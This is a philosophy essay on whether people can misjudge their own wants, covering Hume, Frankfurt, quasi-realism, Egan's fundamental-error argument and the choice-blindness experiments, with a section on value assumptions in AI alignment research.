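# Can a person be wrong about what they want? Religious commitment, philosophical overconfidence and high-stakes reflection on values

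## What "wanting" means and four ways to be wrong about it

People usually give a person the last word on what she wants, especially on the wants she still stands by after thinking them over, even when others know more than she does about medicine or money. Philosophers disagree about how far this authority reaches. Some hold that she can be wrong only about the means to her ends, while others hold that she can also want the wrong things for their own sake. The disagreement matters in practice when someone is about to act on her values in a way she cannot undo.

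Two cases make the question hard. In the first, a religious believer expects to meet arguments and influences over the coming decades that could wear down her faith. She wants permanent protection against them, so that no later doubt could move her, not even one she would then find convincing.

The other case is a confident thinker who has spent years working out a moral theory. She has looked for flaws in it and found none. She can now act on it irreversibly, say by binding a large charitable endowment to it, and she sees no reason to wait.

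A friend of either woman might object that this is not what she really wants. The objection can mean several different things, partly because "want" has several meanings.

### What the word covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes it as a state of mind that typically leads a person to act, feel and think in certain ways. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, and if she can't have it at once, she will feel the urge to make it. These signs usually agree, but when they conflict, what we conclude a person wants can depend on which sign we go by.

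A stated want is what a person reports when asked. A revealed want is what an observer infers from her choices. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out problems with both. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Choices are ambiguous, because an observer who sees an odd choice cannot tell whether the person has an unusual preference or made a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without some normative assumption, an observer cannot infer both what an agent prefers and how rational it is from its behaviour.

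Conduct can also mislead about what attracts a person. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. He borrows Warren Quinn's case of a man whose strange inner state disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. Quinn could not see that this state gave the man any reason to turn radios on. In Heathwood's own example, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full and lets the other have it. She craves it all evening but would make the same choice again. Her stated want, to eat nothing more, is a lie, and her revealed want is for her friend to have the slice, but she is attracted to the slice itself.

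An endorsed value is a want that the person still approves of after thinking about it. The woman in the pizza case endorses her generosity but only tolerates her appetite.

Wants can also be final or derivative. A final want is a want for something for its own sake, and philosophers call its object an end. A derivative want is a want for something because one believes it leads to, or counts as, something else one wants. Wanting a dental appointment for the sake of healthy teeth is derivative. The confident thinker's wish to bind the endowment is also derivative if she has it because she believes that binding it counts as doing right. People cannot always tell which kind of want they have. Heathwood describes a father who very strongly wants to see top grades on his son's report card. His want might be derivative even if he would have to think for a while to say what the grades are important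 for.

### Wants about wants

People also have wants about their own wants. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, imagined two drug addicts with the same physiological condition, both of whom always give in to the craving. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. These are first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. He also has a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have. He wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, and Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire, for a particular desire to move one to act, a second-order volition. When the craving wins, this addict can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is literally his. The other addict never considers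 which of his desires he would like to prevail.

Some disputes about whether people misjudge what they want are disputes about what "want" means. In 1971 Frankfurt used the word broadly, so that an unwilling addict does want the drug. In this sense, a person may want something while he is unaware of wanting it or sincerely believes that he does not. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt used the word more strictly. He describes a father who suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill the son he loves, and recoils from it. Frankfurt grants that the desire is real but denies that the father wants to kill his son. So an unwilling addict who says "I don't want this" is wrong in the broad sense of the word but right in the strict sense.

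Frankfurt allowed that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with little thought, and that she can deceive herself about them as easily as about her first-order desires. A second-order volition becomes an endorsed value only if she has thought about it and still stands by it.

It is also not obvious that the want a person approves of is the truer one. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Joshua Knobe (2024) argues that the addict example gets its force from the badness of heroin. He reverses it by imagining Sandra, who feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends. People tend to see the aversion she rejects as part of her true self. He then takes a neutral case, a student who keeps reading about one subject at night but judges, whenever she reflects, that she ought to study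 another. Knobe reports that most people see the unreflective pull as closer to who she is. These findings describe how people ordinarily think of a true self, and they do not settle which want ought to guide the student. But they do undercut the argument that we should side with reflection because everyone already does.

In Frankfurt's lectures, caring about something means wanting it and also wanting to go on wanting it. A person who cares regards a fading desire as a lapse on her part and takes steps to refresh it, whereas she would not mind losing an idle urge to flick away a crumb. The believer's request is an extreme form of this ordinary wish, since what she asks for is permanent and would bind her even when she no longer saw any point in it.

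### Four errors

Beliefs are meant to represent how things are, whereas desires move people to change things. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation* calls this a difference in direction of fit. A want therefore cannot be false in the way a belief can, and a tradition that draws on David Hume concludes that final wants, meaning wants for something for its own sake, cannot be mistaken at all. Anyone who calls a want mistaken has to say what has gone wrong, and there are four possible answers.

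- (a) A misreading: the person has a false belief about what she now wants.
- (b) A false premise: she has a derivative want that rests on a false belief.
- (c) An unstable end: she has a final want that she would drop after better reflection.
- (d) A wrong end: she has a final want that is wrong by a standard independent of her.

A person can be wrong about what they want by misreading their own desires. In *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Quassim Cassam describes a diner who orders a gin and tonic and realises, the moment it arrives, that it was not what he wanted. Cassam argues that people learn their own desires from evidence, which can mislead them. The diner pictures the drink, remembers last night's, notices how these thoughts make him feel, and infers that he wants one, so fast that he is hardly aware of doing so.

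The man in Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) makes no such mistake about himself. He wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams saw considerations on both sides of whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It is very odd to say that he has such a reason, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. Yet if he drinks, his desire and his belief explain the act in just the way that reasons explain acts. Williams decided that the man has no reason to drink. His rule was that a desire gives a person no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. Both conditions apply here. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he believes it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that false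 belief, but drinking from the bottle will not satisfy it.

One can still ask whether the man wants to drink the petrol. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) raises the same question about a person who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and is tempted to eat it. Intuitively, she desires to eat the plastic apple, but she does not if a theory of desire is meant to say what would be good for her. For sorting errors, it is enough that the man has a want that would disappear once he knew what was in the bottle.

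Disappointment alone does not prove either error, because people leave out conditions when they say what they want. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) discuss Millie, who says while eating a cookie that she wants to drink some milk, but does not touch the spoiled milk in the refrigerator. They argue that she speaks truly, even though only certain ways of drinking milk would satisfy her desire. Refusing the spoiled milk would not show her that she was wrong about what she wanted.

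An unstable end involves a final want, so the person need not have a false belief about means. Williams notes in passing that a person may favour some development because she has not imagined well enough what it would be like, and may lose the desire once she has a more concrete sense of it. Whether she was wrong about what she wanted then depends on what makes reflection "better". This is the main problem for theories that appeal to idealized values, the values a person would have if better informed and after reflecting well.

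One awkward case borders on false premises. A believer may love God for God's own sake, not as a means to anything else, yet she would presumably stop if she came to think that no God exists. Her love depends on a belief, but it isn't derivative. If the belief were false, her love would be an unstable end, because she would lose it when she corrected the belief on reflection.

Williams's paper also gives an example of a wrong end, taken from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no reasoning from his present motives would lead him to enlist. Learning this would not make his family withdraw the claim, because they mean that the reason applies to him whatever his motives are. Williams thought it very plausible that all claims of this kind are false, though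 Finlay (2009) maintains in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that readers have universally misunderstood Williams's argument for this view.

One person can make all four errors in an ordinary life. Take a student who says she wants a career in medicine. Suppose her parents have talked about it since she was small, she has never opened the textbooks she bought, and a rejection letter fills her with relief. She believes she wants to be a doctor, but her present feelings and conduct show that she is misreading herself.

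Suppose instead that she does want the job, because she wants to spend her days talking with patients and thinks the job consists of that. If the job is mostly paperwork, her want rests on a false belief. Once she is told this, she no longer wants the job, but she still wants to spend her days talking with patients.

Or perhaps she wants a doctor's social standing for its own sake. Facts about paperwork will not change that desire. If she spent a year among people who have such standing and thought honestly about why admiration attracts her, she might stop caring about it, which would show that it was an unstable end. But the desire might also survive any reflection she could go through. Someone who still says she is making a mistake is claiming that she has a wrong end, and has to argue for this from a view about what is worth wanting, because nothing in her own psychology will support it.

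### Which errors the theories of value allow

Whether wrong ends exist depends on the nature of value, on which three positions matter here.

Moral realism is the view that some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a person who does not accept such a value is mistaken, even if she has never heard of it and would not care if she had. Realism is compatible with all four errors.

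Anti-realism denies that any values are correct in this way. Many anti-realists still rank a person's values as better or worse, by standards drawn from her own attitudes or those of her community. Misreadings and false premises about ordinary matters remain possible, because they concern plain facts about her mind and her surroundings. Unstable ends also remain possible, and they fit anti-realism most easily when she herself accepts the kind of reflection that would change her mind. Anti-realism rules out wrong ends, except in the weak sense that she may violate her community's standards, which are independent of her but not of everyone.

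Noncognitivism is the view that value judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. On this view, calling cruelty wrong is closer to condemning it than to reporting something about it. Noncognitivists can easily accept misreadings and ordinary false premises as ways of being wrong. They can also accept that it is simply true or false that the student would lose her taste for admiration after a year's thought. But someone who says that losing it would correct a mistake is making a value judgement, which expresses approval of that sort of thinking. A noncognitivist may even tell the student that her goal is wrong no matter what anyone thinks. The noncognitivist is then expressing an attitude they would keep whatever people's opinions were, and on this view the student has not missed any fact about value.

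Frankfurt's lectures show how much error a philosopher can admit while rejecting realism. He argues that things are important to a person only through what she cares about, not in themselves. But he insists that she can be wrong about what is important to her, because what she cannot help caring about is not under her voluntary control and does not change to suit her opinion of it. In a footnote, he leaves open whether the test for importance should include what she would care about if she knew the thing properly. He says his account could easily absorb this change, which would also let in unstable ends. A realist can say that someone who loves death or suffering for its own sake is mistaken, but Frankfurt says that the person's will is deformed and denies that the person has made any error.

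## The view that final wants cannot be mistaken

The classic argument for this view comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume describes a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone. The arithmetic affects what the merchant does only because he wants something that depends on the total, such as paying what he owes. People can learn by reasoning what causes what, but this knowledge doesn't matter to them unless they care about the cause or the effect. Hume concludes that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can't oppose a desire either, since that would take an opposing motive.

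Hume then argues that desires cannot be false. He takes falsehood to be a mismatch between a copy and the thing it represents, and a passion, his word for both desires and emotions, is not a copy of anything. He writes that his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot conflict with truth, and reason has nothing to correct in it.

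This overstates the case, because people are usually angry at someone, and a desire for tea is about tea. But the argument requires only that desires, unlike beliefs, are not meant to match how things are. In an example from Graham Bex-Priestley's *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (2018), someone wants a cat to be on the mat when it isn't. That person is unsatisfied but need not have made a mistake. An opponent of this version could claim that wanting something for its own sake includes representing it as good, which it may not be.

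### What the argument allows

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or when a person chooses means that will not achieve her end. His own example is a fruit that he wants because he expects it to taste excellent. Once someone convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it. Even then, he says, only the judgement was unreasonable.

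Hume holds that, where no false belief is involved, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself. He isn't recommending these preferences, but he thinks they are not false, whatever else may be wrong with them.

Someone who accepts Hume's argument can therefore accept that people can be wrong about what they want in several ways. They can misread their own desires, because beliefs about desires can be false like any other belief. One cause, according to Hume, is that some desires are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. A derivative want can also rest on a false belief, as when a man wants to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. The same can be said of the believer's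 love of God if no God exists, since Hume's rule covers any passion that rests on a false belief, whether or not it is a means to something else.

But she denies that there are wrong ends, because she recognises no independent standard that a final want could fail to meet. Her case against unstable ends is harder to make. The student who stops wanting a doctor's social standing after a year among people who have it may have learned a fact, for instance that admiration wears off quickly. If so, her earlier want rested on a false belief, which Hume already allows for. Or she may have learned no new fact and simply changed. Then she used to want one thing and now wants another, and it is hard to see why the later want should show that the earlier one was a mistake.

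Hume can also explain why the change may still feel to her like a correction. On his view, people mistake calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, for reason because these desires cause so little disturbance. When an ambition fades on reflection, a calm desire may have overcome a violent one without the student discovering anything about what is worth wanting.

This explanation is less convincing when vivid experience changes someone who could already state the facts. The student might have been able to recite everything about the emptiness of status and still say, a year later, that she hadn't understood what she was asking for. A follower of Hume has to say either that she gained a new belief or that the year changed her without correcting her. Theories that appeal to idealized values allow a third description, that she came to see her final want more clearly.

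Economists reach a similar rule in a different way. The standard theory of choice takes a person's preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. A trader could charge her a penny for each swap around the circle and leave her with the drink she started with, three pence poorer. Under the theory, at least one of these preferences has to change, but there is no test for whether tea is worth preferring. The theory also allows for choices based on false beliefs. A buyer who pays for what she thinks is a sound house and gets one with dry rot hasn't got what she preferred.

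One can defend the economist's restraint without Hume's account of the mind, by arguing that people usually know their own tastes better than officials do and that officials who can overrule those tastes may abuse that power. These are good reasons to leave a person's final wants alone in many settings, but they do not show that her wants are free of error. A doctor may respect a patient's refusal of treatment while thinking it a serious mistake.

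### Whether noncognitivists can admit error

Hume's argument concerns wants, but people also judge that what they want is worth wanting. Noncognitivists hold that such a judgement expresses an attitude, so it seems no more capable of error than the want is. The early noncognitivist A. J. Ayer accepted this. According to Bex-Priestley, Ayer held in 1936 that the sentence "stealing is wrong" expresses nothing that could be true or false. More recently, Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, has said that if noncognitivism is true, humans can't be wrong about their values, and the question of how they should think about their values is unimportant.

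Many later noncognitivists, who usually call themselves expressivists, reject that conclusion. Since the 1980s Simon Blackburn has defended quasi-realism, a programme that aims to show that people can go on talking about moral truth and error, and mean it, even if moral judgements express attitudes. On his account, saying "it is true that stealing is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as saying "stealing is wrong". A noncognitivist who condemns cruelty can therefore sincerely say that anyone who values cruelty is mistaken.

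This explains the errors she finds in other people, but not her doubts about herself. Will Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that if calling my own judgement true only repeats the judgement, I still cannot make sense of the thought that it might be false.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explains what it means to think that one's own opinion may be wrong. He admires certain qualities in people who make judgements, among them information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that others form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he is exempt. So when he says "I may be wrong", he is expressing the worry that he would drop his opinion if he had more of the qualities he admires. He compares checking his opinions to repairing a boat at sea, where a sailor has to stand on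 one part while inspecting another.

The confident thinker can use this account without becoming a realist. She might wonder whether she would still hold her moral theory if she knew more history or could better imagine the lives of the people it affects. If she admires that kind of knowledge and imagination, she has a reason to try to find out before she binds the endowment.

### Egan's argument

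Blackburn's account seems to work for ordinary doubts, but Andy Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that it fails for a deeper kind. He called a moral view stable if its holder would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. A fundamental error is a stable view that is mistaken. Step by step, his argument runs as follows.

1. Other people can make fundamental errors. Imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks torturing people is the thing to do, and who would not give this up through any change he would endorse. Anyone who condemns torture will judge that he is wrong.
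2. According to Blackburn, when a speaker thinks that a view of her own may be mistaken, she is thinking that some improving change might lead her to abandon it.
3. If her view is stable, no improving change would lead her to abandon it.
4. She therefore cannot coherently think that a view of hers is both stable and mistaken. Before looking at any evidence about herself, she has a guarantee against fundamental error.
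5. She cannot give other people the same guarantee. They may have a different idea of what counts as an improvement, and she does not have to share it.

Suppose two noncognitivists disagree about eating meat, and neither would change her mind through any process she would call an improvement. Each has to say that the other may be beyond correction but that she herself is not. Egan thinks this conflicts with the ordinary moral conviction that nobody is immune in advance to a kind of moral error that others can make. Egan argues that quasi-realism therefore leads to the smugness Blackburn wanted to avoid.

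Michael Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) adds that every other quasi-realist can claim the same guarantee for herself, which makes it doubtful that the position is coherent. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon, two prominent critics of expressivism, endorsed versions of Egan's objection.

The argument also depends on what it means for a view to survive improvement. A person's standards may shift, so that she approves of a change now but would regret it later, or disapproves now but would later be glad of it. Ridge thinks the relevant test is whether she would endorse each change at the time she makes it. If her view would survive every series of changes that passes this test, she cannot rationally abandon it. On the other readings, she might still be able to.

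### Replies to Egan

Blackburn answered in 2009 that Egan had used "improving change" to mean both a change that really is an improvement and one that the person merely regards as an improvement. Blackburn accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it. But Egan's argument needs the claim that a view is true if nothing the person could recognise as an improvement would undermine it, and Blackburn denies this. Suppose the confident thinker takes every objection to her theory as a sign that the objector lacks rigour. Then nothing she would recognise as an improvement will undermine her theory, but Blackburn does not have to infer that the theory is true, because her idea of rigour may be wrong.

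Ridge agrees that Egan slipped between these senses. But he also agrees with Sebastian Köhler, who argued in 2015 that Blackburn still has to say what state of mind a person is in when she thinks, "My view is stable, but it might be mistaken." An onlooker can easily think this about her because he has his own idea of improvement, but she can use only hers. For a noncognitivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. So she seems to be thinking both that changes she approves of might lead her to give up her view and that none would.

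Ridge's solution relies on the difference between "would" and "could". The confident thinker can believe that her theory would survive every change she would endorse and still allow that it could fail to, just as people expect the sun to rise tomorrow while admitting a tiny chance that it won't. She contradicts herself only if she is completely certain that her theory is stable. Ridge thinks that anyone that certain is already smug, whatever she believes about the nature of value.

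Ridge admits that his answer has to assume that noncognitivists can explain what it is to be more or less confident in a value judgement. If the judgement is an attitude of disapproval, this is much harder to explain than being 70 per cent confident that it will rain, because a person can disapprove strongly while being unsure, or mildly while being sure. Ridge says that he has in effect reduced two problems to one.

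Bex-Priestley doubts that "could" and "would" settle the matter. A modest person who is certain of nothing can still ask what would follow if one of her moral judgements were stable without her knowing it. On the noncognitivist account, he argues, she must answer that the judgement would be true, whereas a realist can say that it might still be false. So Egan was right that quasi-realists cannot say everything that realists say.

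Bex-Priestley doesn't think this does any harm. A noncognitivist can still doubt each of her moral judgements, even the ones she holds most dear, and can still learn from people who are better at moral thinking. The theory rules out only the belief that her false judgements are beyond correction. He counts this as an advantage, because she need not take seriously the radical sceptic's suggestion that Caligula is as likely to be right as she is. A critic could reply that this is too convenient, because the theory would reassure a confident thinker just as much if her moral outlook were badly warped as if it were sound.

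The reassurance also covers only one's present self. Bex-Priestley says that he must check everyone else, including his own past and future selves, for signs of Caligula's condition. This bears on the believer's request for permanent protection, although he does not discuss such cases. Even if she were a noncognitivist, she could think that the woman who would emerge from the procedure might be wrong and unable to find out. That would give her a reason to hesitate that did not depend on any facts about value.

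Gamester finds all these replies inadequate and offers a fuller theory of what makes a value judgement correct. In its first version, a judgement is determinately correct for a person if, however much she has already improved herself by her own standards, she can still reach a point after which she would always hold it. If self-improvement could just as well settle her on the opposite judgement, the question has no determinate answer and she might as well flip a coin. He later revises this version because it gives one person's outlook too much weight. He answers the charge of smugness by saying that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, the matter is indeterminate. The two noncognitivists who disagree about meat would then be on equal terms, provided both outlooks are reasonable. But a noncognitivist has to treat judgements about which outlooks are reasonable as value judgements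 too, so some of Egan's worry may return.

Gamester also points out that a noncognitivist can make sense of her own fundamental error by supposing that noncognitivism is false. If there are facts about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, even the judgements that would survive all her improvements might fail to match them. The noncognitivist thinks no such facts exist, but she can understand what would follow if they did. Anyone less than certain of noncognitivism therefore has some reason to take this kind of error seriously.

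The dispute remains open but narrow, and Egan's website lists a reply to Blackburn among his unfinished papers. Ridge, Bex-Priestley and Gamester all think that a noncognitivist can doubt any particular value she holds. They disagree about whether, and how, she can suppose that one of her values is both wrong and beyond her power to correct. Dai's inference therefore fits Ayer's noncognitivism but not quasi-realism, because a quasi-realist can think that her values are mistaken and care a great deal about how she reflects on them.

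All this is compatible with Hume's premise that a passion represents nothing. A quasi-realist can accept that premise and still criticise a passion from the standpoint of her other attitudes, such as her admiration for imagination and good information. Hume showed at most that a final want cannot be false. The conclusion that it cannot be mistaken in any sense also requires that wants can go wrong only by being false, which quasi-realists deny.

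### An unargued assumption in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on what people intend or value. In *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft essay posted on the forum LessWrong, Dai complains that alignment researchers are too comfortable assuming their preferred theory of value. His example is someone who reasons that moral anti-realism is true, that people therefore can't be wrong about their own values, and that an AI system may as well give them more power to pursue those values. Elsewhere he suggests that many researchers have no explicit theory in mind. They design systems without asking how people should think about their values, and so assume by default that people can't be wrong about them. Dai offers this as his impression of the field and cites no survey.

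The reasoning in his example has a gap even setting noncognitivism aside, because many anti-realists think people can go wrong about their values. Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist who replied to Dai, said there are bad ways to reflect even if reflection has no single correct endpoint.

Dai worries about what happens if the assumption is false. He thinks competition for status drives much of human morality and can push an arbitrary value to an extreme while the people involved see only moral progress. He cites filial piety in China, where devotion to parents became so demanding that people praised someone as a moral example for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. He says alignment researchers tend to picture the person their system will serve as someone like themselves, who is willing to question her moral beliefs, but most people may not be like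 that. Dai argues that if AI gave enormous power to people whose values are unexamined and drift easily, the outcome could be as catastrophic as a takeover by unaligned AI systems, since essentially random values would shape the future in both cases.

The assumption would not make the plan safe even if it were true, because it can be unwise to help someone satisfy wants that are not mistaken. By Hume's argument, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made no error about his values, but it would still be terrible to give him the means to act on them.

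Dai does not propose that designers assume moral realism instead. He says an AI system built to discover and follow objective moral truths would also be disastrous if there were no such truths. He thinks every current theory of value is too controversial to base an alignment plan on.

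## The view that people misread what they now want

Someone who accepts Hume's argument can still allow that people misread their own wants. But philosophers disagree about how people ordinarily find out what they want, so they also disagree about what a misreading is and how common it is.

### Working it out from one's own reactions

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes Katherine, who is watching her small son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. They startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an answer or a question. She could ask whether she ought to have another child, but Lawlor thinks she also faces a separate question, whether she wants one.

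Katherine starts to pay attention to her reactions. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries telling herself "I think I want another" and waits to see whether she resists the idea. She may also notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son. In that case, a desire to relive his childhood would explain her daydreams better than a desire for another child.

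Lawlor calls this method causal self-interpretation. Katherine infers which desire is probably causing her daydreams, pangs and inner remarks. Cassam's diner made the same kind of inference about his gin and tonic, but much faster. Lawlor doesn't claim that every want takes this much work to identify, and she finds it plausible that a thirsty person simply knows she wants a drink.

On this account, people misread their wants as they misread other evidence, by settling on the wrong cause. Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine has found the right one. The desire explains why her mind keeps returning to these images, and once she accepts it, the images change, so that she feels hope and begins to ask how she might fulfil it. Neither sign is conclusive. Some people find an open question so uncomfortable that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it, and they may feel at ease only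 because they have an answer. Katherine might also keep the baby clothes to try out the desire, and for a while live comfortably as if she had it, even though she does not.

A rival view leaves less room for error. Charles Taylor, whom Lawlor discusses, held that putting a feeling into words helps make it what it is, and he tied desires closely to feelings. If he is right, Katherine partly creates the desire when she describes it. Lawlor replies that this doesn't fit Katherine's experience, because she feels that she already does or doesn't want a child and that it is important to find out which. That feeling is some evidence for Lawlor's view, though people can feel that a question has an answer when it has none.

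### More direct ways of knowing

Other philosophers think Katherine's detective work is unusual. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne argues that people mostly learn what they want by looking at the options. When asked whether he wants to eat at the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he thinks mostly about things outside his mind, such as the food, the décor and the journey. If he finds that going to the Indian restaurant is a desirable option, he concludes that he wants to go. His general rule is that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it.

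Byrne first tried a rule about the best option but gave it up for two reasons. He might think the Indian restaurant slightly better and still want sushi too. Or he might dislike both cuisines and his companion, and go to the Indian restaurant only because refusing would cause offence. Going would then be the best option, but he wouldn't want to go.

The rule about desirable options is reliable because people tend to want what they judge desirable, but it isn't infallible. Byrne imagines lying on the sofa in a black mood, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be pleasant and would cheer him up, and not wanting to go. If he followed the rule here, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to go. He thinks he would avoid the mistake because he would notice that he intends to stay on the sofa, although there is nothing to be said for staying, and that he would be on his bike if he wanted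 to cycle.

This check works only when a person's conduct conflicts with her judgement. The confident thinker has a theory on which binding the endowment is desirable, so by Byrne's rule she concludes that she wants to bind it. She also intends to bind it, so she has nothing like the idle bicycle to make her question that conclusion. If the prospect did not attract her, she would want it only in what Heathwood calls the behavioural sense, and she might never notice the lack of attraction.

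Richard Moran argues instead that people have authority about their wants because they form them. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, sets out and criticises his view. Someone who wonders whether she wants to change jobs can answer by considering whether a change is desirable. In reaching a verdict she forms the desire she then reports, so she is closer to announcing a decision than to describing a fact she has observed. Moran accepts that people can also learn about their attitudes in other ways. In an example of his that Lawlor quotes, a woman accepts someone else's word that she feels betrayed. Moran says that unless she can endorse the feeling herself, the information might as well be about another person.

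For Moran, the typical failure is not making up one's mind. A desire may also persist whatever a person decides. She is then estranged from it and has to learn about it from evidence, as an onlooker would.

However, people often have desires that go against their own judgment without feeling estranged from them. In one of Webber's examples, someone decides that it would be good to cycle to work and still wants to drive. Moran himself conceded that an activity can appeal to him precisely because it is disgusting, and that he would still acknowledge the desire as his own. Webber infers that someone working out what she wants must be asking whether a thing attracts her, not whether it is good. But to judge how attractive a new job is, she has to know how much she wants the things it offers, and Moran has not explained how she knows that. His theory may describe how people settle some of their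 wants, but it can't fully explain how they know what they want.

### Wants as anticipated pleasure

In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus considers only wants whose success is measured by the person's own enjoyment, as can be true of a meal, a home or a career. He thinks that inference, whether Lawlor's kind or Byrne's, leaves out what it is to have such a desire. His example is Issa, who is hungry but doesn't know what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her that whenever she wonders this and eats ice cream, she is glad she did. She believes him and heads for the freezer, but Marcus says she is acting on Rudy's advice about what will please her. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and needs no evidence that she wants it. He thinks her desire consists in the pleasure she takes in imagining the ice cream, and that she knows what she wants by having that pleasure. Marcus grants that Lawlor's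 method can lead someone back to a desire she is no longer aware of, but he compares it to a ladder that she doesn't need once she gets there.

For Marcus, a person misreads what she wants when the pleasure she anticipates doesn't match the pleasure she gets. Suppose someone longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable. She could say that she wanted the affair and it was a mistake, or that she only thought she wanted it. Marcus treats the second description as more accurate. He says that even a man on his way to the bar for a scotch can't be certain that scotch is what he wants.

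This makes misreading very common, but largely because of a choice about how to use the word "want". It also has the odd consequence, which Marcus accepts, that whether someone wants a thing today depends on how she would find it later. It seems more natural to say that the longing was real and that her mistake was a false premise about what the affair would be like. Either way, she lacked the experience she needed, and Marcus himself traces much ignorance of desire to lack of exposure.

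Psychologists, above all Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, have studied such expectations under the name affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (1998), which they wrote with three colleagues, asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent academic post. It also asked academics who had already been through the decision how happy they were. The assistant professors expected the result to make a clear difference to their happiness for the first few years, but among those who had been through it, the winners were not noticeably happier than the losers. The study did not follow the same people from forecast to outcome. It also gives no reason to doubt that the assistant professors wanted tenure. At most they were wrong about what tenure would do for them, and some no doubt wanted it for reasons that had little to do with being happy.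 Such a result could be evidence that people misread their present wants only on Marcus's use of the word.

### Choice blindness

A series of experiments from Lund University in Sweden seems to bear on misreading more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the picture they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead. Each participant had either two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose.

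Participants noticed the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Counting everything they said in interviews afterwards raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. They missed switches between dissimilar faces about as often as between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

Participants also explained choices they had not made. Independent raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These could not have been their real reasons. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

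The effect extends beyond pictures. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

A choice of jam matters little to most people. Moral opinions are closer to endorsed values, and Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* that people could miss reversals of these too. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Of the participants, 81 rated general moral principles and the other 79 rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

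The statements on the first page of the questionnaire were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements, some of them reversed, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Each participant then read out and explained three answers, two of them reversed.

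Participants immediately spotted about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed controversies. Still, 69 per cent accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their stated view at least once.

Some of these opinions were strong. Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, and the undetected reversals shifted people's ratings by 4.4 points on average. People were more likely to detect reversals of stronger ratings, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9. Participants who said their moral views were strong in general were no better at detecting reversals than the rest.

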